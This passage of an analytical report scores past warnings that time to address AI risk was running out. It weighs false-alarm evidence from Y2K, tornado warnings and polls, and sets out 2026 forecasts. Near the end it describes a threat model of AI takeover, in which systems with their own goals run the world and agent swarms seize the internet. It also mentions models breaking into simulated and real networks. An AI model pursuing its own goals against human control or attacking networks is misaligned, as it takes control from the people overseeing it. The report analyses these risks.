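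One of the seven premature claims also has no specific date. But in it, company heads told the UN "we do not have long", and most people would take that to mean less than nine years.

### Claims that there was plenty of time

The same rules apply to people who said there was no hurry.

| Year | Claimant | Action put off | Time said to remain | Closing mechanism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
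| 2015 | Ng | Work on the danger of superintelligence | Centuries | Arrival of superintelligence | Undecided |
| About 2017 | Russian ambassador in Geneva, as Russell recalled it | New rules on autonomous weapons | 25 to 30 years | Armies start using them | Wrong |
| 2020 | Etzioni | Work on reliable off-switches | "Ample time" after the first canary | Human-level AI | Undecided |
| 2023 | Sunak | Binding regulation | None given | Not stated | Undecided |

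None of these four reassurances has proved right so far, though four is too few to generalize from. The verdict that one of them failed rests on the same Ukrainian evidence as the "borne out" verdict on autonomous weapons. If Saker's drones never attacked without a human, both verdicts change. Reese, who replied to Musk that human-like AI was a century or more away, is not counted because he made a forecast and gave no advice.

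People who think there is plenty of time may not say so publicly and may just spend their money on something else. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and effective altruists in Oxford of holding bad timelines that then controlled where the money went, and he asks readers to prove him wrong. If he's right, some of the most expensive decisions based on the belief that there was plenty of time were grants, which are much harder to put in a table than public statements.

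### Time allowed and time that remained

For claims that gave a date, we can compare how long people thought they had with how long they actually had. "So far" means the chance to make AI safe is still open.

| Claim | Time allowed | Time that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | 10 years | Almost 27 years so far |
| Joy on assemblers, 2000 | About 20 years | More than 26 years so far |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2005 | Up to 15 years | About 21 years so far |
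| Musk, 2014 | 5 years, 10 at most | 12 years so far |
| Ban on autonomous weapons before first use, 2015 | About 10 years | About 8 years |
| Bengio, 2023 | Up to 14 months | About 29 months, until Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic on a law before AI could break into networks, 2024 | 18 months | 17 months |
| Anthropic on any law at all, 2024 | 18 months | 25 months so far |

Yudkowsky's error was the largest, though he qualified his target. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the message announcing the plan, gave 2010 as the target "assuming we get started soon". Musk's five-year figure was too short by a factor of at least 2.4, and Bengio's by a factor of about two.

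Doubling such deadlines to allow for this record can be risky. A senator who doubled Anthropic's deadline in 2024 would have planned to pass a law by October 2027, a year and a half after a model took over the British institute's simulated network.

### Moving the doubtful cases

A scorer hostile to these claims could count 11 of 12 settled claims as premature, or 92%. They would have to read the pause letter strictly, mark the call for red lines as failed 26 days before its deadline, and add the two-year deadline that newspapers attributed to Clifford. They would also have to point out that governments can still ban autonomous weapons, and give the campaigners no credit for a narrower claim.

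A scorer sympathetic to the claims could exclude the three nanotechnology entries because they aren't about AI, Bengio's because he said "maybe", and the 2017 letter because it gives no date. They could also exclude the claim that no law would be useful after April 2026, because Anthropic never made it. If it then emerged that Chinese spies had taken what Aschenbrenner feared they would, only one of four settled claims would be premature (25%).

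Even without these disputes, nine results are too few to give a precise rate. If the claims were independent and each had the same chance of proving premature, seven out of nine would be consistent with a chance anywhere from 40% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval).

The claims also aren't independent. Yudkowsky, Joy and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology all made the same mistake about assemblers, which they got partly from the same book. Four more entries are the weapons campaign and Anthropic's warning, each split in two. That leaves about five independent claims. If both split warnings count as borne out, three of the five were premature, and the interval for the premature share runs from 15% to 95%. I wouldn't trust any failure rate for AI warnings, high or low, based on this record.

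Forecasters' evidence about the technology has a similar problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources. Several forecasts that agree may therefore contain much less information than they seem to.

### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose made this accusation while moderating a panel in December 2024. He said AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world, and people were starting to discount the predictions. Musk had tried to answer this accusation in advance ten years earlier, writing in his deleted comment that it was "not a case of crying wolf about something I don't understand", IBTimes reported.

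The following month, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, looked for the failed predictions. An investor on Roose's panel had said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world, so the writer started with those two. Victorian doctors did fear that railway travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers were furious about overhead electric wires after one killed a lineman, but the writer found nobody credible who expected either technology to wipe out humanity. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop a particle collider that he thought would make a black hole, and physicists explained why it wouldn't. Fear of the millennium bug is closer to a warning that people acted on, because programmers spent years fixing the problem, though some people later said there had never been one.

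The writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and also drew on years of reading about the subject, but found none. The closest candidates were the 2023 proposals to regulate models above 10^23 operations, which weren't predictions, and StopAI's alleged warning of sudden extinction, which the writer couldn't confirm.

This is a weak method, as the writer admitted. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers were on the same side of the argument. The writer also decided which claims counted as specific, credible and refuted. An opponent judging the same replies might have found a few that did.

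Musk's 2014 warning is the obvious counterexample. It gave two dates, and the second had passed two months before the writer published. The warning should count as a miss, because people would have called it prophetic if an AI had done something terrible in 2018. This holds even if one objects that he spoke only of a "risk", or that a car maker isn't a credible source on AI. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan also predicted catastrophe, but from nanotechnology.

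The table otherwise supports the finding, since no other premature entry is a credible person's prediction that AI would cause a disaster by a date now past. Roose's own argument is also weaker than it sounds. If a model proves harmless, that disproves only the claim that this particular model would do harm. Most people in the table made no such claim, though Bengio came closest to making one.

But the writer was looking for false predictions of disaster, and people can also raise false alarms by announcing a last chance that turns out not to be the last. Safety advocates have a worse record on this. Four of the seven premature entries are about AI, and anyone who heard "we do not have long" in 2017 and "the window is closing fast" in 2024 might understandably be unmoved by the next such warning.

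The writer said it would be fair to conclude that the movement had cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years, by January 2035. Few people in the table have offered a test this definite. It is also stricter than some advocates would accept. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI was 5 to 20 years away, a forecast that can't be proved wrong until 2043.

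Some former doubters have moved the other way. The journalist Dylan Matthews knew several young people who chose careers in AI safety, and thought they were making a pretty bad bet. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he admits that the bet turned out better than he could have imagined. He concedes that they were right about AI becoming enormously important, but says one can grant that without accepting their exact view of its dangers.

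### What gets remembered

Failed dates are easy to remember and mock, but readers can't work out a failure rate from a collection of failures, however accurate each entry is. Garfinkel acknowledged choosing the examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* because they were misses. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, lists 2010 as the "predicted arrival" for a guess the Singularity Institute made in 2001, but the guess was a 15-year range ending in 2020. Although the guess still failed, as the entry points out, reducing it to a single year makes its author look sillier.

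Vague claims are hard to prove wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but learned little, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to score. Lists of failed predictions will therefore include Musk's comment but not von der Leyen's "narrowing window", although Musk took the greater risk of being wrong and gave his listeners more information.

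Early dates also get more publicity than late ones. AI Impacts thinks that optimists about AI are more likely to become experts in it, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A researcher who expects AGI in two years has more reason to write an essay about it than one who expects it in forty. So the warnings on record probably give earlier dates than people in the field expected on average.

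Survivorship bias also distorts the record. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so every past warning that anyone can study comes from a world where extinction didn't happen. This affects the table less than it would a list of doomsday predictions, because a claim in the table can be borne out when people merely lose an option.

### How forecasts of AI have done in general

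Researchers have collected many more AI forecasts than the few deadlines above. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39%) non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

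The joke that futurists always expect AI just in time to save them from dying is unfair. Only 12 of the 55 predictions tested fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the database never recorded who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how people had reached their predictions, and Kurzweil, among others, was on both sides of the comparison. Both men acknowledged the error. AI Impacts didn't have time to redo the comparison, but it had already divided the forecasters into four groups as a rough substitute, and Armstrong worked out how far ahead each group put AI. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers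 in 27%, and everyone else in 13%.

People do seem to have a habit of saying "in 10 to 25 years", and it's strongest among those keenest on AGI. Joy and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology fit this pattern, but recent warnings gave less time. Anthropic allowed 18 months and Aschenbrenner at most two years.

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for Open Philanthropy and then tracked down the original predictions. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people now exaggerate how much there was. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

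A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, about 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first two groups, well over half of the respondents, were too early. But contrary to the usual account, the most cautious answer was also the most common.

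Muehlhauser also warned against reading much into collections of individual forecasts. Of the 65 he examined, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had started the collection, so he thought it might be a "heavily biased sample" of people MIRI already knew.

More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. From June to October 2022, 169 people, some experts in the subject and others "superforecasters" with proven records of accurate prediction, took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

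Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
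| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, so they weren't simply gloomy about technology. Individual forecasters also didn't beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate, which came true for cyberattacks, was also mostly based on extending current trends.

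Other forecasters also underestimated how fast test scores would rise. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an earlier analysis of 64 questions from a forecasting website, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

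People set deadlines too early while also forecasting progress too slowly. These errors are compatible because a model can pass an exam years before it can do any serious damage, and a government can keep an option long after the technology it fears has arrived. The nanotechnology deadlines are not evidence of how well anyone predicts AI scores. The old forecasts of AGI were also guesses about machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas forecasters in the tournament made predictions about tests that models were already taking.

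AI researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI fell from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047, in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or falling back on the old habit of predicting that it is 15 to 25 years away. Real progress seems likelier to me. If researchers always predicted the same number of years, their date would move later as time passed, but the median moved 14 years earlier.

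The tournament's organisers had hoped that good short-term forecasters would agree about the long-term risks, which would help others decide whom to believe. They found no significant correlation between accuracy so far and views on any of the long-term risks. The next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%, and both figures already look low.

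## What a missed deadline says about the next one, and what it costs

Seven of the nine claims tested so far proved premature. People could take that as a reason to ignore a new warning about AI. The strength of that reason depends on how often the person giving the warning would give one even if time were not running out.

To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that some danger is near. Anna warns 80% of the time when it is near and 10% of the time when it isn't. Over 1,000 occasions, the danger is near on 100, and she warns on 80 of those. She also warns on 90 of the other 900. So 80 of her 170 warnings are right, and hearing one should raise your estimate from 10% to about 47%.

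Boris always warns when the danger is near, but he also warns 90% of the time when it isn't. He gives 910 warnings, of which 100 are right, so hearing one should raise your estimate only to about 11%. Boris never misses a danger, and he is nearly useless. (You do learn something on the rare days when he keeps quiet.)

Anna's and Boris's warnings differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a warning is if the danger is near than if it is not. Anna's ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, and Boris's is 100% divided by 90%, or about 1.1. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, which Anna's warning raises to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance.

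A missed deadline helps you tell an Anna from a Boris. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be either. The stranger's first warning should raise your estimate from 10% to about 17%. If nothing happens, you should think the stranger is nine times as likely to be a Boris as an Anna, because Boris gives false alarms nine times as often. The next warning should then raise your estimate from 10% to only about 12%.

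One mistake is very damaging with these numbers because Anna and Boris are so different. If you were deciding whether someone gives false alarms 10% or 20% of the time, a single miss would be weak evidence. Most people who have set deadlines for AI have only one or two that anyone can check.

A poor record is a reason to trust a speaker's word less, but the speaker's evidence has to be judged separately. Yudkowsky was badly wrong about nanotechnology, so people should be slower to believe that he can tell what is coming. His mistake has no bearing on whether Claude Mythos Preview took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network, because the institute ran that test and published the result. But a speaker chooses which evidence to mention, so a poor record is also a good reason to look for what the speaker left out.

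### The patient who took one dose too many

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people often hold the wrong things against those who warn them. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows if it's safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 milligrams and again at 500. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

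The doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous, and every drug is poisonous at some dose. Alexander thinks the same is true of AI. He was answering critics of SB 1047, who said that safety campaigners had already panicked over models trained with 10^23 and 10^24 operations and were now panicking over bigger ones. (He gives the bill's threshold as 10^25. It was 10^26, but his argument doesn't depend on the figure.) He writes that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. If so, people are only arguing about when it will be able to, and it makes sense to keep checking, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing. AI has since become able to hack important systems.

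Alexander also describes a case that his argument doesn't cover. A character called Penny Panic says before every election that if the Republicans win, they will cancel elections and rule as dictators. They win, they don't do it, and she says it again next time. A later election isn't inherently more dangerous than an earlier one, the way a larger dose is more dangerous than a smaller one. So people should keep the same estimate of the risk from one election to the next unless they get new evidence.

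The surer Penny sounded, the faster they should stop trusting her. Suppose she says the chance is 90% per term, you think it is practically zero, and you settle halfway between, at 45%. Alexander calculates that after three harmless terms, your estimate should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, three harmless terms would hardly count against her, because even if she were right, there would be a 94% chance of getting through them all.

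This is a good defence of people who say that the next model might be dangerous and should be tested, but a much weaker one of people who announce a last chance. A doctor who says "this is your last chance to stop" at 100, 250 and 500 milligrams has been wrong three times, even though the drug is deadly. Bengio was giving the first kind of warning, as Alexander's doctor does, when he said in 2023 that "maybe already the next generation" of models could be very dangerous. Musk's "10 years at most" set a deadline, so he deserves less sympathy for missing it.

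### Eight safe steps

Suppose a drug becomes fatal at one of ten doses, each equally likely. A patient has worked up through the first eight and is still alive. The fatal dose must be the ninth or the tenth, so the chance that the ninth will kill is 50%, up from 10% for the first. The patient feels safer after every dose, even though surviving it raises the chance that the next one will be fatal.

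The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule in the eighteenth century for a different situation, in which every trial carries the same chance of disaster but nobody knows what that chance is. The rule starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a disaster is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of getting through one more as well is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving the next trial, and what remains is the chance of disaster:

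chance of disaster on the next trial = 1/(*n* + 2)

After eight safe trials this is 1/10, or 10%.

| Next step | Safe steps so far | Chance of disaster if the threshold is at one of ten steps | Chance of disaster by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 2nd | 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 5th | 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 9th | 8 | 50% | 10% |
| 10th | 9 | 100% | 9% |

So the same eight safe steps can be alarming or reassuring, depending on which calculation applies. The threshold calculation suits claims about what AI models can do, because each generation is more capable than the one before. Laplace's rule suits dangers that recur at about the same strength, such as the chance each year that spies will steal from a laboratory whose security hasn't changed. It also suits the claim, made before each international summit, that governments won't get another opportunity to agree, since after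 four or five summits it's reasonable to expect another.

Neither calculation is very reliable as a forecast. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of disaster on the first trial, which is absurd for most things people try. The threshold calculation assumes that the danger lies somewhere in the ten steps. If the chance of that is only 50%, the risk is 5% at the first step and about 8% at the ninth, so it still rises, but only slightly. Alexander's argument gives good reason to think that AI becomes dangerous at some level, but no reason to think that the level is close.

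A doctor would do better to take blood tests. The AI Security Institute did something similar when it counted how many steps of its simulated attack each model completed, so anyone following the results could see models getting closer to the end. But such a test only works for a danger that someone has thought of and knows how to measure.

### The millennium bug

Some warnings look foolish afterwards because people acted on them. In the 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read the year as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears that power and water would fail and bank account records would disappear. Programmers spent years rewriting old code, and almost nothing went wrong on the day.

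The official American view was that the work had paid off. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion and judged the spending necessary. The failures it listed, most of them quickly fixed, included late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, and trouble with a spy satellite.

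The economist John Quiggin argued both before and after 1 January 2000 that most of the money spent on the Y2K problem was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to countries that had done much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force was so worried that it advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong in either country, or in the many small businesses that had made no repairs. Quiggin concludes that the repairs did prevent some minor problems, but that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

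The committee offered several explanations for the puzzle of the unprepared countries. These countries had started late but could copy methods that others had already worked out, they did a lot in the last two months, and many temporarily set their computers' clocks back. Quiggin replies that if copying was so easy, Australia should have done what Italy did.

The evidence on computer chips built into machines supports him. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) reports that experts who met after the event were surprised by how little had gone wrong. One explanation they gave was that fewer chips were vulnerable than people had feared. Before the date change, a check of computers across Cambridge University's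 departments and colleges found no bug that would have done serious harm if left unfixed until January.

The bug was real, though. In surveys, over 70% of companies said they had run into it before the new year, usually without the public noticing. So the warning was probably right about old payroll and accounting programs and wrong about lifts and power stations, and much of the money went on the second kind of system.

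Quiggin also explains why nobody in charge wanted to take the cheaper course. An official who said "let's wait and see" would be blamed if something failed. One who spent millions on repairs was safe either way, because if nothing happened, the official could credit the repairs. But The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* describes how other people took the same quiet night as evidence that the problem had been overblown, perhaps to give programmers a giant pay day.

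We can say this much about the millennium bug only because some countries, such as Italy, did little about it. With AI there may be no such country to compare against. If governments force companies to test their models and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to check what would have happened without the tests.

Successful warnings can also make a good forecaster look bad. If someone correctly warns of ten disasters and people prevent eight of them, a careless scorer will say the forecaster was wrong 80% of the time. Claims that people acted on therefore get a separate verdict in this report. But this excuses very few of the AI warnings that proved premature. For example, nanotech assemblers haven't been built, but not because people listened to Joy.

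### Warnings that nobody survives to confirm

No historian will ever record a correct warning of human extinction. Suppose that on each of 100 planets, somebody warns of extinction once a century and is right 30% of the time. After five centuries, about 17 planets still have people on them, and historians on each find a record of five warnings, all false alarms. Historians would find the same record on another 100 planets where the danger was always imaginary, so people on both kinds of planet would say "they've said it five times and we're still here."

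Survival may still be evidence that there was no danger. In this example, 100 of the 117 planets that are still inhabited were never in danger, so a historian who could be on any of them might reasonably think that theirs was probably one of the 100. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid, since only historians who survive can do it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him.

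If Leslie is right, long survival is some evidence that the danger was smaller than people said. It is much better evidence about constant dangers, such as asteroids, than about AI, because the models people fear most don't exist yet. For now, smaller accidents provide more useful evidence, because people survive to report them.

### "Too successful too soon"

People who worry about AI have argued since at least 2023 about how listeners actually react to a missed deadline. In June of that year, about a week after the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the risks of AI at Cambridge, posted a note saying the campaign to raise the alarm might have been "too successful too soon".

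He thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. In that case, he wrote, by 2028 "that whole 2023 furore" would start to look a bit silly. AI would have brought many benefits and some ordinary harms, and politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would be embarrassed. The real danger would then be just beginning, and it would be harder to get anyone to listen. He didn't think the campaign had been a mistake, but he wanted people to say clearly that they didn't know when the danger would arrive, and to give other reasons for starting early, such as how long the work would take. He also advised them not to antagonise researchers who cared about AI's present harms, since those researchers might well look right in five years.

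Several people replied that he was too worried. One said that even if the dangerous kind of AI was twenty or thirty years off, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this plausible or even likely. Another pointed out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change had kept the public's attention for decades, although the worst they warned of hadn't happened.

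Someone else thought this was far too hopeful. If people used AI every day without harm, they might be impressed by it, but that wouldn't make them fear it. They would say the doomsayers had tried to hold back something wonderful, and they would keep saying so until the doomsayers' predictions came true.

2028 is still ahead, but the hopeful reply has done better so far. By the end of 2026, models had broken into real companies' computers, and many people who had laughed at the pause letter no longer thought it silly. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear was about a world in which AI developed slowly, and it has not been fairly tested because AI has not developed slowly.

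### What tornado warnings show

The best measurements of how false alarms affect people come from weather forecasting. For about three in four tornado warnings in the United States, no tornado touches down in the area during the time the warning covers. Forecasters have long feared that these false alarms will lead people to stop taking shelter.

The most worrying result links false alarms to deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the country from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), they estimated 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. They had no data on what people in each tornado's path did, so they could only infer that false alarms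 had made people slower to shelter.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in the county soon after each of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves, and the odds of acting were about 18% lower for every ten percentage points on the false-alarm rate. But people had little idea what the rate was. Nearly two-thirds said false alarms almost never happened in their area, when in most of these counties they made up over half of all warnings. It's hard to see how a rate that people don't notice could change what they do. Only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urged considerable caution about the result.

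*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later and larger study, did not find the effect. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The actual false-alarm rate in people's counties averaged about 87%, while those who estimated it guessed 39%. The actual rate did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who always take shelter notice more of the false alarms. After a false alarm, people reported feeling relieved and grateful, and no angrier than during the warning.

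In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found that people who thought National Weather Service warnings were inaccurate trusted the agency less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. But the question was about a hypothetical warning, so respondents didn't have to act on their answers.

Some people who stay put after a warning aren't complacent. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in 2017. Most of the survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead had been in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The interviews have the same gap as the history of extinction warnings,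 since anyone who ignored the sirens and died could not take part. Even so, the point about shelters probably applies to AI. A government may do nothing about a warning because it doesn't know what to do, rather than because of earlier false alarms.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer program. People made worse decisions when the program gave false alarms very often, but also when it gave very few. Cutting the number slightly made no significant difference. People who were told the probability of ice followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Other experiments also found benefits from giving probabilities. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, flat recommendations worked less well than probabilities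 because they sounded certain and then turned out wrong, and a forecast that gave both kept most of the advantages of each. In *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people understood tornado warnings better and trusted them more when the warnings included a probability.

Forecasters don't need to be sure before they warn. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as the precaution against it, a sensible person would put up with 99 false alarms for every real one. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds that people may stop responding as false alarms pile up. Suppose one forecaster warns before all ten of a decade's disasters, but gives so many false alarms that only 30% of people respond. Another warns before only six of the ten, and 80% respond. The first gets people to safety in the equivalent of three disasters, and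 the second in the equivalent of 4.8. With different numbers the first could do better, and nobody knows what the numbers are for AI.

Applying the tornado figures to AI would be rash. A family hears several tornado warnings a year, has a few minutes to act, and loses half an hour in the cellar if nothing comes. A government that acts on a warning about AI may have to pass a law, fight an industry and wait years to find out whether it was right. The finding about probabilities seems the most likely to hold in both cases, but few people who have set deadlines for AI gave a probability.

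### What polls can show about crying wolf

Americans' concern about AI rose in 2023, the year of the loudest warnings, and held steady for about the next two years. If missed deadlines had made the public stop listening, one might have expected it to fall. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38% said they were more concerned than excited. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, 52% did. The figure was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, a period in which many companies released new models without causing a global catastrophe.

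This is weak evidence against the idea that campaigners cried wolf. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so people worried about losing a job or about fake videos will give the same answer as people worried about extinction. Concern could have stayed level because new worries about work replaced old worries about catastrophe. The jump in 2023 can't be attributed to the warnings either, because millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time that year, and the experience may have frightened them.

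The events of 2026 are no easier to interpret. Politicians became more willing to act that year, and the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September found a huge audience, so many people were clearly still prepared to listen. But they had just seen what Mythos Preview could do, and after that they may have stopped caring who had said what. They may also have forgiven the earlier false alarms, or never heard of them.

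An experiment could separate these explanations better than another poll. Researchers could remind half of a large group of people about Musk's missed dates, then show everyone the same new warning. If the reminded half took it less seriously, the difference would directly measure how much a missed deadline damages the credibility of the next person who sets one.

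## How the deadlines of 2026 compare with the earlier ones

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano had helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, led alignment at OpenAI, and just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he was describing a takeover in which AI systems with goals of their own would run the world, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

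A week later, Christiano told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was nearer 10% than 1%, and that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover within three years at close to 50% if the companies take no steps to prevent it.

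Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from thieves. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the algorithm work, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A company that saw its models going wrong would want to slow down, but that might not help if China could steal the models or the methods used to build them.

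The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", published its own forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause, then an international agreement.

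Amodei expects trouble about as soon but asks for less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company and companies in democracies to agree to limit their speed, followed by an attempt at a global deal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for a law, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He still thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

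Others who say time is short are less definite. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called on governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The next day, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) said that every country must "immediately" license AI companies and halt AI that improves itself.

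### What would show each claim to be premature

A reader has to supply a date for the last three claims. The end of 2029 is a fair choice because Christiano's three years will have just ended by then.

| Claimant | Action urged | Date given | Closing mechanism | Premature if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Pause work on algorithms until secrets are safe | November 2029 | Superintelligence, with theft making it hard to slow down | In November 2029 people still control the best AI and can still arrange such a pause |
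| AI Futures Project | Pause or slow down, then agree internationally | End of 2027 | AI that does AI research better than people | In January 2028 no such AI exists and a pause is no harder to arrange |
| Amodei | Slow down and let evaluators in | September 2027 at the latest | Agent swarms that nobody can contain | By then no test or accident has shown agents close to this, and companies can still agree to slow down |
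| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Develop tools for slowing AI | None | Not stated | At the end of 2029 governments can start this work as easily as in July 2026 |
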